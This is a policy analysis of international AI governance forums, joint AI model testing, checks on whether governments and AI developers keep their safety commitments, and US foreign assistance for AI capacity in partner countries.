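The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was its first chair. At the launch, the members planned to work on AI-generated content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

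They have since published three joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes one of how well models' safeguards held up in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Working together on this made sense because no single institute is likely to have native speakers of all these languages.

The most recent of the three, from July 2025, concerned AI agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cyberattacks. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages while two other models judged their behaviour. Human annotators then assessed the results, but they could consult the judge models' verdicts, which may have biased them towards agreeing. The participants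 mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the scores mattered less.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined what each member did in all three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, started by annotating results and moved on to designing tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Its staff co-authored the report on agents, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

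Adan and colleagues rightly add that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. A donor could find out by giving the Kenyan team access to the models and some computing time, then asking it to redo part of the test. If the team succeeds, the network has built testing capacity in a partner country; otherwise, Kenya has mostly supplied expertise to other countries' institutes.

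The same researchers looked at twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test designs, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and access to models. Researchers who designed a test without controlling those resources were at most partly independent. This result partly reflects the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without a provider's approval. It is still a useful warning to a government that is about to accept a year of free computing credits as capacity.

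In 2025 members argued over the network's name. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reported that the Americans wanted to replace the word with "standards" and the British with "security". Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "safety". *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that in December the members settled on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator.

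The British institute still looks for dangerous abilities under its new name, so a change of name alone is weak evidence of a change in work. The network's recent output is better evidence, though there is little of it. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how evaluators outside the AI companies can choose a ready-made test that a computer can grade, get the best performance out of a model and check the automatic grades against human judgement.

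A new testing unit in a partner country could use this guide from its first week. But the guide does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous things. It also doesn't explain how to interpret the results, which is what a minister would most want to know. The summer's break-ins made the work on agents urgent, and UK AISI says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that further guidance will pay particular attention to them.

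The United States is still a member, but neither the report on agents nor the title page of the multilingual report lists it among the participants. Membership doesn't guarantee access to models either. The Trump administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1.

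### Many members or close cooperation

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that like-minded allies can cooperate most deeply on AI, while broader groups have less common ground. Testers also have practical reasons to prefer small groups. If test questions leak, developers may train their models on the answers, and a detailed account of how somebody defeated a safeguard can help other attackers. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible, but would withhold sensitive material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as UK AISI reports.

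A small group can also cover a large share of frontier AI. According to Brookings, the UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The institutes' network could therefore do a great deal without China if the United States took a full part. Without US participation, the other members depend mostly on what American companies choose to show them.

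The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is at the other extreme. The UN said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined an international discussion of AI. This figure looks a little too high, because it would mean that at most 82 of the UN's 193 members had joined one earlier, yet New Delhi had 88 endorsers, nearly all of them national governments. The UN may have counted only certain earlier initiatives. Even so, the dialogue clearly reached dozens of governments that other forums had left out.

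Those governments left with little they could use. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical implementation, but mentioned no practical step they had agreed on. Several people at a later Brookings discussion saw Geneva more positively, as the first real chance for governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America to influence global AI governance, although others found the talks abstract.

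The UN's scientific panel may be more useful than the dialogue. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. A ministry with no AI specialists can use the panel's report to check a company's claims without paying a consultant. But the panel's co-chairs decided not to recommend policies, because they thought this would politicise its evidence, so the ministry still has to work out what to do. The panel also has a three-year remit, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

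Regional bodies could offer a compromise. Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in 2025 to create an AI safety network, and the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Either could organise shared testing for its members. But the African Union has 55 members with very different needs, and it could take years to approve a plan for shared testers. Ten neighbouring countries could start a joint service on their own and ask the African Union to recognise it later.

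Among the older forums, the G7 has the easiest access to company executives. In June, its leaders had lunch with the heads of leading AI companies at their summit in Évian, France. France had also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to parts of the summit. The G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents, but their most detailed AI commitments concerned children's safety. The OECD is slower and less prominent, but it has permanent staff who can maintain a definition or a database after politicians lose interest.

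### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China each lead a group that the other has not joined. The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain group, in December 2025, and ten new partners joined at its second summit in June 2026. Pax Silica may help officials trace chips, which has some value for safety, but its members did not create it to test AI models.

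Several participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan. They said that after the June restrictions on Anthropic, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A government that joins for this reason is in a weak position to make demands about safety.

China's group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By August China counted 38 founders, none of them from the G7 or the EU.

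The Russian analyst Anna Sytnik describes the rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each member has one vote on the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI. It doesn't provide for a permanent panel of independent experts or cap the share of funding that can come from one donor. A rich member or company could therefore pay for most of the projects and have far more influence than one vote would give it.

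Speakers in the Brookings discussion said WAICO was more for show than a source of clear commitments, and that few African countries had joined. The criticism about African membership seems unfair, since Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counted ten African states among the 29 original signatories. The criticism about commitments is stronger. Xi Jinping's most specific offer around the launch was 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. That is 1,000 places a year, or about 27 a year for each of the other 37 founders if nobody else took part. A country could staff a decent testing unit with 27 well-trained people, but the offer was for AI training in general, and many of the courses may teach people to use AI rather than to check it.

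WAICO is still getting started. China was the first founder to approve the agreement, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia accepted it later that month, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

Kazakhstan belongs to both the American group, Pax Silica, and its Chinese rival, WAICO, and its experience should show whether others can do the same. Сытник reports that Washington has drafted but not finalised a warning that countries joining WAICO could lose their place in Pax Silica. Singapore, a Pax Silica member, was still considering its invitation to WAICO, while Bangladesh had chosen to be an observer. Observer status is a sensible choice for a government that wants to assess the training before risking its access to American chips.

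### The American objection to global governance

The Trump administration objects to global AI governance in principle. Its officials argue that international bureaucracies would slow innovation and that the UN should not control the technology. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the UN panel. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke at the launch of the Geneva dialogue, although CSIS described the United States as absent. Brookings reports that she talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

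Part of this objection is reasonable. If most members of a global body have no frontier developer, they can vote for strict rules while a few other countries bear most of the cost. Authoritarian governments might also use common rules on "safe" AI to justify censorship. A global body that takes years to agree on a text would also struggle to keep up with models that change every few months.

Kerry and colleagues are far more enthusiastic about international cooperation, but they also think a central authority would be premature. They prefer many overlapping forums, so that others can continue if one fails, and point out that the internet works without a central governing body. Having many forums addresses the American worry about central control, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage because they don't have enough diplomats to attend them all.

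Supporters of the UN reply that it is not trying to take control. The dialogue can't impose rules, and the panel won't recommend any. Guterres bases his case on fairness. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he said at the WAICO launch that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That is a good argument for giving every country a seat, but a seat alone doesn't enable a country such as Barbados to inspect an American model.

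About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a more demanding proposal in October, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, arguing that companies' voluntary promises were not enough. Their proposal is much closer to what the administration rejects, so they would have to persuade the administration or start without it. A registry without American companies' reports would miss many of the most important incidents.

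The administration is more flexible in practice than in its speeches. It remains in the institutes' network, leads Pax Silica and has agreed to an incident channel with China. According to LBC, it also changed its mind about British access to models after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied it. Diplomats will probably have more success in Washington by asking for a specific technical arrangement than by asking the administration to support global governance.

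### Matching the purpose to the forum

An official can narrow the choice in four steps:

1. Write down what should exist when the work is finished, such as a fraud test in Kiswahili that Kenyan staff can run themselves.
2. List the governments and companies whose refusal would make it useless, then look for the smallest forum that includes them.
3. Find out who would do the work after the meeting, who would pay them and whether they could legally share the results.
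4. Ask for a small trial within a year, and decide in advance what result would justify staying.

For shared testing, the institutes' network is the first choice. A country outside it could form a small regional group and ask one of the network's members to help. Either way, the country's negotiators should insist that its own staff run some of the tests, because staff who only annotate another institute's results learn only part of the job.

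Incident reporting needs two arrangements. Response teams that can stop an ongoing attack need to be warned within hours, so warnings should go through direct channels between a few governments. Learning from past incidents takes longer and works better with many countries, but they need to describe incidents in the same way. The OECD's classification is a reasonable place to start, and participants in the Brookings discussion mentioned efforts to get more people to use it.

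Forums are mostly poor sources of funding, so a ministry should usually go to a donor or development bank. A joint request from a regional body may carry more weight than separate requests from individual ministries. WAICO's members may benefit from Chinese training places, but they should ask to see the syllabus first.

Common rules are the hardest thing to agree on, because they need the support of both AI powers and neither will accept much. The G20 is probably the best forum for negotiating them. Britain will hold its presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the presidency to focus mainly on a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI, LBC reports. Given Trump's opposition, the members are more likely to agree on principles than on enforced standards. A government that wants binding rules sooner will have to make them at home or with its neighbours.

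Forums tend to keep meeting after they have stopped being useful, since no host wants to end them. Warning signs include members sending more junior people each year, a new declaration that repeats the last one, and hosts spending more time announcing investments than discussing risks. For a technical group, the worst signs are that it stops publishing joint work and that the members with the best access to models stop taking part.

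The institutes' network shows both signs, but it completed its guide only this year and has promised work on agents, so it would be too early to leave now. If the network still hasn't run a new joint test by the end of 2027, a member such as Kenya would do better to send its testers to work directly with the British or Singaporean institute.

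## Checking whether commitments are kept

Deciding whether to stay in a forum is easier if somebody checks whether its members keep their promises. Volunteers in the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto have done this for the G7 every year since 1996, and a sister group scores the G20 on the same scale.

### How researchers score the G7

G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of them, chosen to reflect the breadth of the agenda. Analysts searched public documents and press reports for what each of the seven countries and the EU had done by 1 June 2026. For each commitment, a member scored +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment.

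The group then averages the marks and turns them into percentages, so that +1 becomes 100 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and −1 becomes 0. The conversion is rather generous, because eight governments that had all only made a start would score 50 per cent. The average for Kananaskis was 80 per cent, down from 92 for the 2024 summit and 96 for 2023.

Two of the 20 commitments were specifically about AI. In one, leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. In the other, they promised to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Each scored 88 per cent, with six members fully compliant and two partly compliant. A government could comply with the first by continuing to fund a programme it already had.

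Neither commitment had much to do with safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, noted that the leaders had mostly left the governance of frontier AI out of their discussions. The sample is also small, since the analysts scored only roughly one AI commitment in 23. According to Scott, in *G7 France*, the summit produced 70 technology commitments, of which just over 67 per cent, or about 47, concerned AI.

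The report gave its highest score to a vague promise and its lowest to a much more specific one. "We are determined to enhance border management and enforcement" scored 100 per cent. It is hard to see how any government could have failed, since all of them do something about their borders every year. The lowest score of the 20, 31 per cent, went to the leaders' promise of a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria, traceability and a study of market effects.

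An invented example shows how this could happen with AI safety. Suppose the eight members make one vague promise and one precise one:

| | Vague promise | Precise promise |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | We will promote safe AI | Each of us will hire 20 new AI testers by 1 June |
| What members do | All eight pay for a conference they already held every year | Five members hire 14 testers each; three hire five each |
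| Marks | Eight of +1 | Five of 0, three of −1 |
| Score | 100% | 31% |
| New testers | 0 | 85 |

The example assumes that the analysts treat hiring five testers out of 20 as a failure. If they called it partial compliance, the precise promise would score 50 per cent, still half the conferences' score. The scale also gives the same mark for hiring 14 testers as for hiring 19. Analysts could be more informative by reporting that the members had hired 85 of the 160 promised testers, or 53 per cent, but only if the promise contains a number.

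The Toronto researchers aren't really to blame for this. They work unpaid and published 671 pages so that others could check their scores. Those scores measure compliance, and officials shouldn't quote them as evidence of impact.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are easier for outsiders to check. Sixteen developers, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In these frameworks, companies explain how they will test for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and how they will respond.

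An early list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that eleven of the 20 companies had published safety frameworks around the deadline, although xAI had produced only a draft. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had proposed this kind of framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies in March, after Nvidia had published, and METR still counted twelve in December.

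By then, six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, as METR noted. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

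The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and gave six an F and none higher than a B−. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarises the same results as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short. The share that kept the promise on time was therefore 55 per cent if publishing any framework was enough, and 38 per cent if the framework had to contain everything the companies had promised.

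The deadline probably made a difference, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the last week or so before it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, so those did not result from the promise.

The frameworks are weaker than their number suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

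The researchers acknowledge that a young industry was bound to do badly on that test. Their comparison between companies is more useful. A developer that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more without devising anything new. Instead, many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. G42's third-place ranking deserves some caution because the researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the company's framework.

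In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Four of the twelve frameworks had no conditions for halting development, according to METR's December review.

A company can also publish a framework and later remove the difficult parts. xAI's draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that the final framework in August no longer included those thresholds. Anyone who checked only whether xAI had published a final framework would have recorded this as progress.

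Larger developers have since changed their promises too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and may grade harshly, but anyone can compare the old and new texts. The comparison takes patience because a policy can change several times in a year. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 by November. Some revisions probably improve a policy, but an evaluator still has to know which version applied when the company released a particular model.

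Signing up more companies may not help much either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises to the US government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, each scored at least 66 per cent, while the other ten averaged about 41 per cent. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The association publishes advice on meeting such commitments, and its members can afford staff to write the documents, so better paperwork may explain part of the gap.

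### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. The code has 11 actions, and the OECD runs a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they carry them out. This system started in February 2025 and produced 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The number of participating organisations was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) by CAIDP, an AI policy group in Washington.

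Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version, mainly to attract smaller firms. By 30 November its website listed 60 reports from about 43 organisations, and 35 of those reports had appeared since the start of October. These numbers overstate the success, because the organisations include a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Of the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have ever reported. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies have not.

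OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version when it was launched. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Mistral was among those that had not, and Amazon's latest report dated from October 2025. The others aren't exactly late, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and only encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next review.

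Nobody checks whether the answers are true before they go online. The OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports, and that its recognition of an organisation doesn't certify compliance with the code. The Hiroshima system does improve on the nuclear summits, which had no common reporting template, because a ministry can compare two suppliers' answers to the same question. But the ministry still has to find out for itself whether a supplier tests its models as thoroughly as it claims.

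### What happened when banks started paying attention

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering. It cannot make laws, and its standards are formally only recommendations. But it checks whether countries follow them, and a country that does badly can lose money.

To check a country, officials from other countries study its laws, spend around two weeks there interviewing police, regulators and banks, and write a report. They mark the laws against 40 recommendations, then separately judge whether the system achieves 11 results, such as whether the authorities actually confiscate criminals' money. The task force's members discuss the report before publishing it.

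A country with poor marks usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the task force adds it to a public "grey list" and agrees an action plan with deadlines. Inspectors visit again before the country can leave the list. The task force also keeps a shorter blacklist, which has long included Iran and North Korea, and calls on governments to take stronger measures against the countries on it.

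Banks then apply most of the pressure. Their own regulators can fine them for handling criminal money, so they may ask customers in a listed country for more documents, delay payments or stop serving them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. That seems very large for the effect of listing alone, because countries often have other troubles when they are listed. Using data on international payment messages, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments but saw little clear effect on trade.

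A 2019 study by the political scientist Julia Morse found that the lists significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. By late 2022 the task force had listed nearly a hundred countries, and about three-quarters had reformed enough to be removed. Some would have reformed anyway, so that share overstates the effect of listing.

Enforcing the laws has been much harder. The task force's own 2022 review found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had assessed, 97 per cent received low or moderate marks for preventing money laundering through private businesses.

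For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international standards, which require them to establish who the client is. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. This suggests that sustained pressure can change behaviour as well as laws, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

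### Whether AI developers face similar pressure

Macron's proposal in November 2026 to make the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access is the closest any leader has come to suggesting a grey list for AI. In a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said the participants had made commitments on independent assessment, warnings about serious incidents and the responsibility of developers. But as dpa-AFX reported the proposal, companies would only have to agree to the principles, which takes little effort.

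To work like the task force, the proposal would need a standard precise enough for a company to fail, reviewers with access to the company, a public verdict, and customers who lose something if they ignore that verdict. Some of these exist already. Europe's standard is the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, and signatories have to send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public can't read.

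The AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission can fine a developer and, as a last resort, order it to withdraw a model from the European market. European law already sets a stronger condition than the one Macron proposed. That condition would put real pressure on developers if they believed the Commission would enforce it.

California instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each breach of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a breach. The fine is too small to worry the largest companies, and it gives developers an incentive to promise less, since that reduces their legal risk. The task force mostly avoids this problem because the country under review doesn't write its own standard.

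AI has no good equivalent of the banks. A hospital or an insurer that buys a poorly tested model doesn't usually face a fine for that alone. If regulators held these customers responsible for using models that had failed an independent review, the customers would have a reason to ask for the results, and cloud companies might then refuse to host models that had not been reviewed. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, and reviewers would need much better access to models than most governments have now.

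The grey list also works best on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. The leading AI developers have more bargaining power, because their customers badly want the newest models and European businesses would immediately lose any model that Europe shut out. Access conditions would therefore probably win only the same modest concessions as joint purchasing, such as incident reports.

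Governments might then be tempted to list countries with weak AI oversight instead of companies. Such a list would be much easier to enforce, but it would mostly harm the partner countries that aid programmes are meant to help and would have little effect on developers.

### Writing a commitment that an outsider can check

Officials can do a lot of this work before a leader announces anything. Besides naming an act, an owner, a date, a budget and a review, they should:

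1. Record the starting point in the text. This makes it harder to claim credit for an annual conference or an old programme.
2. Promise a quantity where possible, and ask evaluators to publish the amount delivered as well as a pass or fail.
3. Ask for evidence of use. Passing a law on AI incidents is a start, but the number of incidents that the authority investigated is a better measure.
4. Keep every version of the text online, with a date and a reason for each change. The promise in force on the first day should remain the one that evaluators use.
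5. Choose a checker who doesn't work for the government or company making the promise, pay for the work in advance, and let the checker publish without approval.
6. Decide what will happen after a failure. A donor could hold back the last payment, or a ministry could stop buying from the supplier.

Suppose a small state's response team can find a given piece of software on 40 of the state's 200 ministry websites within two hours of a warning, and the government promises to raise this to 180 by the end of 2027. A neighbouring country's team would choose the software and the day, run the drill without notice and publish the result within a month. If the response team found the software on 130 sites, the government would have missed its target and would probably get a 0 on the G7 scale. But the published result would show that the team had added 90 of the promised 140 sites.

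## Designing a foreign assistance programme

A government that has promised to find vulnerable software on 180 of its 200 websites may be unable to pay analysts to do it. A donor that wants to help must decide the assistance's purpose, recipient, form, duration and conditions, and choose an organisation to carry out the work. The US State Department has made these choices repeatedly for AI. It usually publishes an invitation for proposals before awarding money, so outsiders can read what it wanted to achieve.

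### Purpose

In mid-2024 the U.S. State Department's cyber and digital bureau invited proposals to help other governments write AI policies. It offered up to $3 million over 36 months, according to the department's *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*. Suggested activities included training in the American government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and assessments of how AI tools affect human rights.

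Two years later the same bureau offered $4 million, again over 36 months, for quite different work. The U.S. State Department's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* describes countries "who will ultimately purchase and integrate American AI technologies". The programme's overall goal is to help American companies increase their share of the world market, counter the spread of Chinese technology and get emerging economies to adopt American AI. The bureau also wants to discourage regulation that it considers excessive.

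The earlier programme also served American interests. Its money came from the Countering PRC Influence Fund, which Congress created to compete with China, and its main goal began with demonstrating "visible U.S. leadership on AI" at the UN. It belonged to a wider American partnership that already aimed to expand markets for American technology. The 2026 programme still allows for work on privacy and algorithmic transparency.

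The definition of success changed most. In 2024 the bureau planned to count people trained, meetings held and policies improved. In 2026 it kept similar measures but added the number of deals it had supported, how many involved an American company and what they were worth in dollars. The programme would score lower on the added measures if a ministry used its training to reject a badly tested American product.

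The 2026 programme could even reduce AI safety capacity, because legal powers are part of that capacity. Suppose a partner country wants to require test results from any company that sells AI to its hospitals. An adviser whose employer wants fewer barriers for American companies might recommend dropping the requirement. The adviser might be right that the rule was badly written, but the ministry would have good reason to get a second opinion.

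A foreign assistance budget line can evidently pay for human rights workshops under one president and sales promotion under the next. The 2026 programme uses funds that Congress approved in March 2024, while Joe Biden was president, so the funding did not force the change.

Larger sums went to equipment and supply chains. In February 2026 the department opened a competition for up to $200 million to get affordable Android and iOS smartphones to people across the Indo-Pacific (Quesada, 2026, *State Department Launches Edge AI Package Developments*). In August it sought about $50 million for a system to track AI chips, minerals and other components (U.S. State Department, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*). The system's stated aims are secure supply chains and faster customs clearance, but it could also help trace smuggled chips.

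### Recipient

Donors like to help many countries at once. The bureau wanted its $3 million programme to cover 12 to 24 priority countries in six regions. That is about $42,000 to $83,000 per country per year, before deducting the organisers' own costs and the money for campaign groups and other non-government organisations. Even the higher amount is less than the $100,000 assumed earlier for one analyst on a small state's response team.

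AI Connect II, which the department ran with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, spread its help even more widely. *State Department, Atlantic Council Partner on AI Connect II Program* (Cooper, 2024) reported a planned cohort of 150 officials, academics and business people. The Atlantic Council's *AI Connect* describes more than 100 participants from over 60 countries, or about two from each. Two people can return with useful ideas and contacts, but they are probably too few to run a testing unit.

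The recipient doesn't have to be a government. In spring 2024 the U.S. State Department's nonproliferation bureau offered $2 million for work on protecting AI developers from theft and leaks. The department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* describes a project in which experts would first agree on good security practices and then try them out at one AI developer outside the United States. The same bureau had commissioned the plan by Harris and colleagues, which it received in late February, and it was taking questions about the grant by mid-April. That is a little soon for the plan to have led to the grant, since officials normally take months to prepare one, but the bureau was clearly doing more about AI than commissioning reports.

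A security pilot at one company has a clearer route to reducing risk than a workshop for twenty governments, because preventing the theft of a model also prevents thieves from misusing it. However, a rich company should pay for its own security. The grant makes more sense for a university laboratory or a small developer that has dangerous models but little money to secure them.

Some of the other potential recipients are wealthy countries. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department's nonproliferation bureau closed a competition worth up to $30 million to help partners protect sensitive technologies. The department's *Build Partner Capabilities to Protect Critical Advanced and Emerging Technologies* names 40 possible partners, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Australia. Including them is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent theft, because theft happens where the technology is. But totals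 for "aid for AI" may then include money for countries richer than the United States.

### Training, experts, equipment, access and salaries

**Training** is the most common form of help and the easiest to count. AI Connect II offered monthly webinars, regional workshops and travel money for conferences. Its first eight webinars were an introduction and sessions on international principles, human-centred AI, sustainable development, explainability, jobs, children's safety and the courts. These are sensible subjects for officials writing a national strategy, but none of the webinars was mainly about testing a model or responding to an attack. The programme could therefore have succeeded completely without improving those skills.

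Short courses can be more practical. In 2025, Pakistani police and digital specialists spent 18 days in four American cities studying digital forensics and how to deal with threats, according to Meridian International Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Meridian is a Washington organisation that runs exchanges for the State Department. It says the visitors gained useful contacts and insights, but reports no later results.

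**Posted experts** work inside a ministry for months or years. The US Treasury has placed advisers in foreign finance ministries and central banks since the early 1990s, so the American government knows how to do this, but its AI programmes mostly offer advice remotely or through workshops. An adviser who is in the building when an incident begins can notice if someone who should be in the meeting is missing. However, one good technical expert can cost as much as a series of webinars.

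Equipment is useful only if someone can operate it. The Pax Silica project would give Panama's customs service an AI system that checks shipping documents, x-ray images and photographs for signs that goods aren't what the importer declared. The project also includes training and a connection to existing customs systems, which is better design than leaving those parts to somebody else.

**Model access** can mean free use of commercial AI models or free computing time. In September 2024 the U.S. State Department and eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which was supposed to provide computing, technical training and local datasets to developing countries. The department's announcement said that the partners would together "commit more than $100 million". Its later flyer, *Partnership for Global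 Inclusivity on AI*, said that they had "announced plans to provide" the same amount.

Much of that sum would probably have been in credits rather than cash. A company can value a credit at its normal selling price even though the service costs less to provide, and the recipient may become a paying customer when the credit runs out. Credits are still worth having, especially for testers who can't afford to run large evaluations. They should come with written permission to test the supplier's own models and publish the faults, which ordinary terms of service may not allow.

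A response team needs money for **salaries** most, and donors seem least willing to provide it. None of these American programmes makes paying a partner government's staff a central activity. The 2026 adoption programme comes closest, since its organisers could help a government devise "compensation adjustments" to keep trained staff, but the government would still have to find the money.

### Length and conditions

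The nonproliferation grants lasted 12 to 18 months for the pilot at an AI developer and 15 months for the $30 million competition. The department preferred two years for the Pax Silica project and allowed three years for the two policy programmes. Fifteen months is enough to assess a laboratory's security and replace its locks and software, but setting up a new government unit in that time would be difficult because the ministry might spend most of a year getting permission to hire.

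Longer grants are more exposed to political change. If an American programme starts at a random point in a president's four-year term, one lasting three years has a 75 per cent chance of still being open at the next inauguration, compared with 31 per cent for a 15-month programme. The donor can reduce any damage by scheduling the most important parts first. Partners should seek to receive equipment and passwords in the first year.

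Donors usually set conditions to protect their money and their policies. For the rights programme, the department wanted some workshops and civil society campaigning to fit American policy preferences. For the Pax Silica project, it reserved the right to approve every foreign participant.

A donor concerned with safety would also set conditions that make the new capacity usable. Before buying equipment for a response team, it could require the partner government to give the team the legal power to disconnect a ministry's system. It might ask for reports of incidents that could affect other countries, and forbid the use of donated tools against journalists or opposition politicians. The partner should set conditions as well. A customs service, for example, should know who will hold its shipping data and whether it can keep using the platform if its government has a dispute with the United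 States.

### Who carries it out

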